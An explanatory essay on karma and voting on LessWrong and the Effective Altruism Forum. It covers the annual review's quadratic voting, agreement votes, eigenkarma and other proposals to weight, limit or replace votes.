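By the end of the discussion, the participant who had argued hardest for blind voting accepted that most people seemed to prefer taking a post's current total into account to some extent. If so, authors should be careful about reading a downvote as dislike, since the voter may like the post but think it already has enough karma.

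### Scores and the annual review

LessWrong's annual review is the best available check on scores, because users evaluate the same posts again after the excitement has worn off. Every December, they start voting on posts from the previous calendar year. They judge how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, rather than whether they want to see more like it.

*Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of posts from 2024, sets out the rules. A post needs positive votes from at least two people to get past the first stage. In the second stage, which lasts a month, people write reviews, and only posts with at least one review reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, a vote of strength 4 costs 10, and a vote of strength 9 costs 45. These prices follow the formula

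cost = n(n + 1) / 2

where n is the strength of the vote. The system is called quadratic voting because the cost rises roughly with the square of the strength. Someone could give a vote of strength 9 to eleven posts, or spend nearly everything on a single vote of strength 31. Ordinary strong votes cost nothing, but in the review, caring a lot about one post means having less to say about the rest.

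In the first review, one voter spent 465 of their 500 points on a vote of −30 against a post called *Realism about Rationality*. In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a member of the team offered at least $100 for the best analyses of that review, which prompted a user to compare the results with the posts' ordinary scores. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one outlier, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that ordinary scores can account for 13% of the variation in review results, or 18% without the outlier.

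The outlier was *Affordance Widths*, which finished at −140. Its author was very unpopular, and a member of the team thought people had voted to keep him out of a book of the site's best writing. The team member considered the post's main idea basically true, though not good enough for the top 35, and doubted it would have scored anywhere near −140 if voters hadn't known who wrote it. This made him worry that prestige had also influenced rankings across the whole review, in less obvious ways.

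*2019 Review* reported little correlation between karma scores and the review's results in either of its first two years. Habryka was pleased, because he trusted the review's results much more than a list of posts sorted by karma, and he thought a review that produced the same ranking as karma would have been a lot of work for nothing.

A correlation of about 0.4 doesn't mean that scores were mostly noise. The first review covered 75 posts out of roughly 1,500, and people had nominated these because they already thought well of them. Ordinary scores may be much better at separating those 75 from the rest than at ranking the 75. The review results were also imprecise, so no measure could correlate very closely with them. Half the posts had 17 votes or fewer, and two or three people with moderately strong opinions could move a post about ten places.

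The relationship also changed along the scale. One reader of the data saw a fairly steady rise up to about 150 points and no clear pattern above that. He suspected that popular posts had kept collecting votes because they were already popular. A team member suggested another cause, that every vote on the site before June 2018 had been cast at full strength.

Voters often disagreed, even about the winners. Every post in the first review had at least five positive votes, and all but one had at least one negative vote. Different groups of voters also chose different winners. Among Alignment Forum users, the technical post *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?* rose into the overall top ten. In the review of posts from 2020, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID won by a wide margin among all voters, while Alignment Forum users clearly preferred a draft report on when advanced AI would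 arrive.

The review can miss good posts as well. *Thoughts on Human Models* ranked low in the 2019 results, although a colleague of one of its authors considered it among the five most important posts in years for people working on AI safety. The colleague later regretted not writing a review, having held back partly because a short note saying that the post deserved more votes seemed uncouth. If even a two-sentence review had started an argument, voters would have known that somebody thought so highly of the post.

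A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* suggested an "anti-review" to find posts that had been popular but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Someone replied that the existing review already did this, since anyone could list the high-scoring posts and remove those that did well in the review. But posts could end up on that list because people had forgotten them, as well as because people had changed their minds about them. Critics also had a reason not to review a bad post that nobody else had reviewed, since even a negative review would qualify it for the final vote.

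The reviews have covered a small part of the site. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* counts 4,826 posts from 2024. People nominated 671 of them, and 196 finished with a review and a positive vote total. For the other 96%, the ordinary score is usually the only public judgement. Joe Carlsmith wrote the winning post and five others in the top 50. Voters knew the posts were his, so the results can't show how much he owed to their quality and how much to his reputation.

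### Effort and value

One researcher spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which received 71 and 36 karma. During a break he wrote three short posts in a few hours each, and they received 57, 60 and 121. The short posts took about a twentieth of the effort and averaged 79 karma, compared with 54 for the other two.

He was not surprised, because a month's work tends to produce boring technical detail, he wrote, while a few hours produce stories, rants and wild speculation, which are more fun to read. His advice for anyone who wanted karma was to choose a clickbait title, join a current argument, support something the community already believed and make the post easy to read. He thought following this advice would probably make a post less valuable. In his experience, a thorough review of earlier research lowered a post's score, though an academic referee would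 welcome it. He preferred to judge a post by whether it would have taught his former self a lot, and he was proud of several that had scored very little. A reader answered that he couldn't ignore scores entirely, because they affected how many people read his work.

Five posts by one person can't establish a rule. Kaj Sotala, the moderator who had banned Eugine_Nier, succeeded with posts at every level of effort. One that took little effort had 163 points, and one that took moderate effort had 299. His summary of the book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, which took a lot of work, had 336 and came seventh in the review of 2019's posts. Effort may raise a score when it goes into making a difficult subject readable, but not when it goes into checking details.

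*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compared the scores of eight Effective Altruism Forum posts with numerical estimates of how much good they had done, and found a correlation of 0.4. With so few posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The analysis also cites a larger comparison by Nathan Young, who used the forum's vote on the best writing of its first decade. He found a correlation of 0.47 between posts' rankings in that vote and their rankings by inflation-adjusted score. His method was rough, since he gave every post outside the top 371 by score the same rank of 1,000. Still, his result is close to those from LessWrong's first review.

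*Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* used the gap between votes and considered opinions to find neglected work. The forum had asked users to mark the posts they had found most valuable that year. Its author divided the number of marks by the score raised to the power of 1.5:

underrated value = marks / score^1.5

A post with 20 marks and 100 points gets 20/1,000, or 0.02. One with 4 marks and 25 points gets 4/125, or 0.032, and ranks higher. Simply dividing marks by points would have put the first post ahead, at 0.20 to 0.16. The steeper formula is meant to favor posts that few people noticed.

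### Agreement votes

A single vote cannot show whether the voter found a comment useful or thought it was true. Before LessWrong had separate votes for these, one user complained that people mostly voted for what they agreed with. He said a visitor with a different opinion would find a page of highly rated comments on one side and leave. He asked for separate votes on quality and agreement. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum was tired of getting downvotes for supplying useful information in support of an unpopular argument.

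LessWrong tested several voting designs. In *Open Thread* (2022), users could vote on a comment's overall quality and on several other scales, and add emoji reactions. By July the site had settled on two votes for each comment, one for overall approval and one for agreement. The Effective Altruism Forum later adopted the same system.

In the January test, the site weighted votes on every scale by the voter's karma and allowed strong votes on all of them. Only the overall vote affected the author's user karma. The final version probably works the same way, although the *LessWrong FAQ* doesn't say so. If it does, an agreement score of 12 could come from twelve newcomers or two established users. A user who tried an early version had expected the number to show how many people clicked "agree".

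Together the two numbers can show things that neither shows alone. If a comment has a score of 40 and an agreement score of −15, readers were glad somebody had made the argument but mostly didn't accept it. Under the old single vote, the same comment might have ended up near zero, as if nobody cared about it. A comment with a score of −10 and an agreement score of 20 probably made a point that readers accepted, but in a way they disliked, perhaps because it was rude or off topic.

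Comments whose karma and agreement scores diverge attract attention because they are unusual. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* describes a search for them on the Effective Altruism Forum, prompted by a comment with strong agreement and heavy downvotes. Somebody had already pointed out the best example, and a reader noticed that most of the extreme scores came from heated controversies. A LessWrong user also observed that the two scores usually rose and fell together there.

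This can happen for innocent reasons. One user said he did want to recommend comments more when he agreed with them. If someone asks a factual question, other people should see the correct answer first, but in a speculative thread a surprising mistake may be worth more than an obvious truth. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that people could separate the two judgments, and expected their political biases to show up in both numbers. Someone replied that asking people two questions would make them notice the difference, and that even a small improvement was worth having.

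A comment's overall votes and agreement votes don't necessarily come from the same people. One early tester cast many more agreement votes than overall votes because he agreed or disagreed with many comments that he thought were merely OK. Another did the reverse because the discussion concerned events he hadn't witnessed, and he didn't feel entitled to agree or disagree. A difference between a comment's two scores may therefore partly reflect who cast each kind of vote.

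LessWrong added agreement votes to comments but not to posts. A long post usually makes many claims, and an agreement vote wouldn't show which of them the reader agreed with. One suggestion was to let authors name the central claim. Without a separate way to vote on agreement, a post's score still mixes approval with agreement.

### User karma as a credential

User karma uses votes on individual posts and comments to rate the person who wrote them. The *LessWrong FAQ* describes users with high karma as having earned the community's "respect and trust", even though it tells voters not to judge users.

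User karma is a sum, so someone with 2,000 modest comments can have far more of it than someone with ten excellent posts. The table compares these two hypothetical writers on other measures, along with a third who wrote the same ten posts plus 500 comments. It counts only points from other people.

| Writer | Items | User karma | Average score | Items with 100+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comments at 3 points each | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 | 0 |
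| 10 posts at 150 points each | 10 | 1,500 | 150 | 10 |
| 10 posts at 150 points and 500 comments at 3 | 510 | 3,000 | 5.9 | 10 |

Using the average instead of the total would put the writer of the ten posts ahead of the commenter but create a worse problem. The third writer has done everything the second has and also written 500 decent comments, yet averages 5.9 points to the second writer's 150. Anyone who cared about their average would stop answering questions. Counting only items with at least 100 points treats the second and third writers alike, but gives the commenter no credit for years of useful replies. That count also depends on how many people were reading the site when each post appeared.

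A karma total depends as much on how long someone has been writing as on how much they write. Someone who earns 500 karma a year has 1,000 after two years and 7,000 after fourteen, even if the quality of their writing never changes. A newcomer who earns three times as much each year would need almost five years to catch up with the fourteen-year veteran, even if the veteran stopped earning karma.

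The team's use of karma in the annual review reflects these doubts. After the first review, the team let people with less than 1,000 karma vote but gave those above that threshold three times the weight. A single point of karma could therefore triple someone's influence, and further karma added nothing. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which explained the switch to weighting by strong-vote strength, called the old rule an "arbitrary cliff" and karma "a pretty messy indicator".

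There is little direct evidence on what sort of person has high karma. *No apparent Dunning-Kruger effect for LW participation* used a survey from the old site, in which people reported their IQ and American college entrance exam scores. Among more than 800 respondents, a combined measure of these scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the logarithm of karma. That accounts for about 1% of the variation, so karma was not a useful guide to test performance. Karma correlated more strongly, at 0.17, with how much of Yudkowsky's writing respondents had read. People may have misreported their test scores, and doing well on tests is not the same as having good judgement about essays.

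Formal education predicted karma no better. Respondents with doctorates averaged 1,100 karma and those with master's degrees 503. Respondents with two-year degrees had the highest average, 1,485, probably because a few of them commented a great deal.

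## Other ways of weighting or limiting votes

User karma counts every point equally, no matter who gave it, so a hundred points from newcomers strengthen an author's vote as much as a hundred from the site's most careful readers. Eigenkarma, which the relaunch team planned to use in 2017, would have taken into account who cast each upvote.

### How eigenkarma works

Suppose a forum has three users. Ann has given 10 upvotes to Ben and 10 to Cal. Ben has given 4 upvotes, all to Ann. Cal has given 10 to Ann and 10 to Ben. If every vote is worth 1 point, Ben has 20 karma, Ann has 14, and Cal has 10.

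To calculate eigenkarma, the site starts everyone with the same amount of trust, say 30 points. Each user then passes all their trust to the people they have upvoted, in proportion to how many upvotes they gave each person. For example, Ann sends half of hers to Ben and half to Cal, Ben sends all of his to Ann, and Cal splits his between Ann and Ben. The site repeats this until the totals stop changing.

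| Round | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 41.3 | 30 | 18.8 |
| Final | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Another round doesn't change the final totals. Ann passes on her 40 points and gets back Ben's 30 and half of Cal's 20. She comes first even though Ben received more upvotes, because all of Ben's trust goes to her.

Fake accounts don't help here. If Cal opens twenty accounts to upvote himself and nobody upvotes them, their starting trust flows to him in the first round and then on to the other users, so the final shares don't change.

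Collusion is harder to prevent. If Cal also upvotes Dan, and Dan and Eve upvote only each other, trust can reach the pair but never leaves, so they eventually hold all of it. One commenter predicted in 2017 that eigenkarma would fail because "communities are excellent at collusion", and said PageRank had failed for the same reason. Someone replied that PageRank had made Google's search far better than its competitors', and that LessWrong would face fewer attackers with less to gain.

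The usual fix is to take back a fixed share of everyone's trust in each round and redistribute it. If every account got an equal part, Dan could collect most of it by opening more accounts. An early supporter of eigenkarma proposed giving it only to a few named accounts, which avoids this problem. Suppose Cal divides his upvotes equally among Ann, Ben and Dan, and 20% of all trust returns to Ann in each round. Dan and Eve then end up with about 22% of the trust between them instead of all of it, which is still more than Cal's 16%.

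Rooting also makes it hard for anyone to gain influence without the approval of those at the root. *Dynamic karma and static karma* proposed that trust spread outward from the moderators. A commenter asked what would happen to a group whose posts were excellent but not to the moderators' taste. The proposer replied that such a group came close to the definition of a spammer, and asked by what other standard its posts could be excellent.

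### Why LessWrong kept a plain total

By 2019 Habryka had doubts about eigenkarma, and *Improving on the Karma System* (Harms, 2021) quotes them at length. He worried that new users without voting power would lose an easy way to start taking part, and that the site would need separate numbers for the points on a person's writing, their total karma and their trust.

Habryka also objected that points would no longer correspond to votes. In the three-user example, if Ben starts upvoting Cal as well as Ann, Ann's trust falls even though nobody has changed their mind about her. Habryka thought this would make karma a much weaker reward for writing. He still expected eigenkarma to be better at filtering content, but a colleague had guessed that simple weighting would produce nearly the same results.

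In 2023 a user called finkelbaum tried to find out what had become of the plan but found no information about what the team had built. LessWrong still adds up points, as it did in 2017.

### A separate network for every reader

That year volunteers from a group called Alignment Ecosystem Development released a prototype with no global score. *EigenKarma* (2023) describes a personal trust network for each reader, which grows as they upvote people. If Ann looks at Cal's profile, she sees how much the people she trusts have upvoted him. A million upvotes from strangers would not change what she sees. Ann's network is roughly the calculation in which trust kept returning to her, and Ben's would return trust to him.

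Critics objected that liking someone's writing is different from trusting their votes. One didn't want upvotes on a person's mathematics to become indirect support for Buddhism. Another pointed out that prolific authors would gain too much. A reader who upvotes 20 of one author's 200 posts and all 5 of another's probably trusts the second author more, but the network would give the first four times as much trust. One possible remedy was to limit how many upvotes for one author could count. A Russian-language poker forum avoided the problem by letting its members rate each other directly, from −100 to 100. One member found these ratings very useful for deciding whom to lend money to.

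Personal scores also make it harder to see what a whole community values. The developers' solution was to show everyone the forum from the moderators' point of view, and they ran a version like this on at least one Discord server. But this brings back a single score based on a few chosen people.

The prototype also had a privacy problem, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. A developer said the network would therefore have to be voluntary and would probably leave out downvotes.

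The volunteers tested the system in a few small communities and sought $75,000 to employ the lead developer for a year. A user opened a prediction market on whether LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum would adopt it by 2025. Both sites still weighted votes by karma in 2025, and the prototype doesn't appear to have spread much further. Advogato, an earlier trust-based site for free-software developers, had closed. A commenter who mentioned it didn't know why it had failed but wondered whether the lack of personal networks was to blame.

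### Rewarding people who judge well

Harms proposed a system that would check whether people vote well, which neither kind of eigenkarma does. Readers would rate posts from half a star to five stars, and each rating would count in proportion to the reader's reputation as a judge, which writing would not raise. The site would pick a sample of posts for moderators to review carefully. Readers whose earlier ratings had pointed towards the moderator's would then take reputation from those whose ratings hadn't.

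Each rating works as a bet. Every post starts with two artificial ratings of 1.75 and 3.75 stars, each with a weight of 1. If a user with a reputation of 3 gives the post 4 stars, the average rises from 2.75 to 3.5. The site then bets that a moderator would give 3 stars or fewer, and estimates that the user has a 71.5% chance of winning. The stake comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money a gambler should risk. For an even bet it is

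stake = reputation × (2 × chance of winning − 1)

The user therefore stakes 3 × 0.43, or 1.29 points of reputation.

Harms at first wanted to average the ratings. A reader pointed out that anyone who thought a 2-star post deserved 3.5 would give it 5 to pull the average up. Harms switched to a weighted median. While the median is below 3.5, a rating of 5 raises the post no more than a rating of 3.5 does.

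The proposal addresses the complaint that good writers may be bad judges. Its weakness is that it rewards people for predicting what the moderators will think, so an expert who is right when the moderators are wrong loses influence. Several users preferred to leave karma alone. One feared that people would start gaming any score that attracted more attention, and another pointed out that the proposal requires logarithms and integrals, while karma requires addition. A LessWrong developer thought the team was unlikely to use stars, because many people are used to giving five stars to anything they like. The team tried other designs and added agreement votes.

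### Limits on strong votes

Other proposals would keep user karma but restrict the most powerful votes. In 2018, the user who had complained that people could recognize powerful votes suggested the simplest restriction, a cap of about 5 points. By early 2020 at least 430 people had enough karma for a 5-point vote, so a sudden jump of 5 would not have identified the voter. A milder reform, proposed in *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, would have made a strong vote worth twice a normal one, or 4 points for anyone with at least 1,000 karma.

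A cap on vote strength would weaken the site's defence against crowds of new accounts. If it reduced regulars' votes from 6 points to 5, 40 regulars could no longer outvote 200 new accounts casting 1-point votes, only cancel them out.

A budget for strong votes could keep people from using them all the time. *LW Update 2018-07-01* described a plan to weaken a user's strong votes as they cast more of them. The LessWrong team hoped people would then feel free to strong-vote their own comment if they thought it was their most important contribution, without seeming to boast. The published scale left this out, and one reason may be a developer's reply to *Dynamic karma and static karma*, a post that had also proposed votes people could use up. He argued that readers would have to compare each comment with everything else they might want to vote on, and that people hate using up anything limited,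 giving the example that he had used two health potions in over 200 hours of playing four Final Fantasy games.

If he was typical, a budget would make careful people even more reluctant to cast strong votes. LessWrong does use a budget in its annual review, but there voters choose among a fixed list of posts and know when voting ends.

*Forum Proposal* suggested that users should be able to give awards out of their own karma. Its author had nearly 10,000 karma and could add 8 points to anything without giving up any of it. Giving up karma would make praise more meaningful, but generous users could lose influence. If awards reduced the karma total that sets vote strength, a user with 1,000 karma who gave away 100 would have a strong vote worth 5 points instead of 6 and a normal vote worth 1 instead of 2.

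LessWrong limits how many votes a person can cast in an hour or a day, to stop anyone from gaining undue influence by voting on everything. One reader hit the hourly limit partway through a thread of 101 comments. Because the highest-scoring comments came first, the reader had used every vote on comments that didn't need more votes and had none left for good ones lower down.

Users have also proposed requiring people to explain their strong votes. In 2018 one suggested a short private message to the author, arguing that hearing how a comment had helped someone is more rewarding than 10 points. A developer liked this but said it would take more work to build. In the 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter of weighting wanted strong voters to leave a public comment, because he found unexplained downvotes frustrating. Either rule would reveal who had voted and conflict with the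 LessWrong team's view that nobody should have to justify a vote.

Users also wanted more choice than normal and strong votes. One disliked being able to give 2 or 6 points but not 1 or 4, though the team had already rejected letting voters choose any strength because it would demand too much of them. The same user suggested that voters enter the score they thought a comment should have. If someone entered 20, their vote would count as an upvote while the score was below 20 and as a downvote if it rose above. This would automate what many target voters did by hand and make the order of votes matter much less.

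Jason, who had compared strong downvotes to cutting off debate, proposed the most precise limit. When the site decided whether to hide something, at most a third of the votes on each side could count as strong. In his example, a comment has nine upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, which normally gives it a score of −6. Under his rule, only the 9-point downvote would count as strong and the other two would count as normal votes worth 2 points each, so the comment would have 5 points and stay visible.

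The rule has a loophole. If three more people each cast a 1-point downvote, there are six downvotes, and two of them may count as strong. The total on that side becomes

−9 − 8 − 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −22

Three 1-point votes have moved the score by 9 points, and one person with three fake accounts could have cast them. Jason also wanted the site to hide a comment only if it had more downvotes than upvotes. Under that rule, the comment in his example would have stayed visible even with the extra votes.

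### Counting people as well as points

LessWrong uses a version of this for its rate limits. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* lists the rules as of January 2025. A user is limited to one comment a day if their last 20 posts and comments total −5 karma or lower and at least four different people have downvoted them. The team requires four downvoters so that one angry person or a small clique can't silence anyone.

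The developer who designed the limits later admitted that counting downvoters didn't work well enough. Anyone who writes a lot collects a few downvoters, even if most readers like their work. If a user's recent total is 4 points and four people have each downvoted something, a further 9-point downvote from one of those four lowers the total to −5 and triggers the limit. A user who had run into the limits thought strong votes should count for only twice as much as normal ones.

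In 2026 Habryka suggested a similar rule for hiding comments. The site would collapse a comment only if at least two people had downvoted it, however strong their votes were, so one veteran could no longer hide a newcomer's comment.

Czynski wanted to go much further. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* lists reforms in order of how useful Czynski thought they would be. The mildest would still display weighted scores but sort posts and comments by unweighted votes. A comment with ten 1-point upvotes would then appear above one with 30 points from five established users. A stronger reform would give everyone one equal vote.

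Both would help people with fake accounts as much as newcomers. With ten fake accounts, Eugine Nier could have put any comment he chose above one that nine real people had upvoted. Moderators would have to catch such accounts before they affected the order of comments, whereas under the present scale one 10-point vote can cancel all ten fake votes.

### Changing how people earn stronger votes

Czynski also proposed that comments no longer count towards vote strength. Someone who had written 2,000 comments worth 3 points each would drop from an 8-point strong vote to a 1-point one, while someone who had written ten posts worth 150 points each would keep a 6-point strong vote. Said Achmiz, who had earned most of his karma from comments, would have lost much of his voting power, as would people who spend their time answering beginners' questions.

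An average would also reduce the advantage of writing a lot. In the discussion of *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the 2017 announcement of the new site, a user offered this formula as an illustration:

karma = (upvotes − 3 × downvotes) × items^0.3 / reads

"Items" is the number of posts and comments a person has written, and "reads" is how often people have read them. If two writers have the same approval rate but one has written 200 times as much, that writer gets about 4.9 times as much karma. Someone objected that dividing by reads would penalize writers whose articles brought the site's ideas to a wider audience.

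Averaging a user's points over everything they have written discourages them from posting anything ordinary. *Revisiting the karma system* includes a suggestion that partly avoids this by dividing the points by the number of votes the user has received, so that a comment nobody votes on doesn't lower their average. The suggestion also includes a prior, or assumed starting record. If everyone begins with ten imaginary votes averaging 1.5 points, a newcomer who gets a single 9-point upvote averages (15 + 9)/11, or about 2.2, instead of 9.

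Another commenter on the 2017 announcement wanted to count only the points above a threshold. With a threshold of 5, a comment with 3 points would add nothing to its author's karma and a post with 150 would add 145. The 2,000 modest comments would earn no karma but wouldn't lower anyone's average. Karma inflation would slowly weaken the rule unless the team kept raising the threshold.

All these formulas give up some protection against sockpuppets and ban evasion. When a user complained that karma measured quantity more than quality, another replied that this was "a feature, not a bug", because it made sockpuppets take a lot of work and bans hard to recover from. A banned user can write one excellent comment on a new account much more easily than a thousand decent ones.

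Karma could also decay, as rankings do in many online games. If everyone lost 10% a year, someone who earned 500 karma a year would level off at about 5,000. A user who left in 2015 with 12,000 karma and returned in 2026 would have about 3,800, and a strong vote worth 7 points instead of 9. Decay would reduce the voting power of users who return after a long absence, but regulars would also lose karma whenever they took a break.

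### Forums without votes

Maxwell said he would try having no votes on a new forum, and suggested controlling its quality through an application process for new users. One reader said he was "allergic" to applications and would probably never have joined LessWrong if it had required one. Maxwell had imagined a quick and transparent process, but agreed that it might be better to drop the idea.

A more basic objection, from a member of the LessWrong staff, was that screening people through applications doesn't sort their individual pieces of writing, as votes do. Somebody who writes twenty things may produce only a few that most readers should see. A site without votes also still ranks posts. If a page shows the latest discussions first, the posts that attract the most comments stay at the top, whether people are praising them or arguing.

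A less drastic option is to keep the votes but hide the totals. One user argued in 2021 that this would reduce groupthink without any downside, since the site could still put the best comments first. The reply was that scores give some idea of how good each comment is, while the order shows only which is better. In the 2026 discussion of *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, Habryka said he was perhaps "just sold" on hiding the scores of comments under posts for the first hour. He opposed doing the same for posts, because an early downvote can bury a post and he can't rescue it if he can't see its score.

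Czynski thought the old rule at Overcoming Bias, which required contributors to email their post and their name, would be a good enough application process because it would put off almost everyone. Czynski's first choice was for people to write on their own blogs and for LessWrong to become a list of links to them, perhaps ordered by votes.
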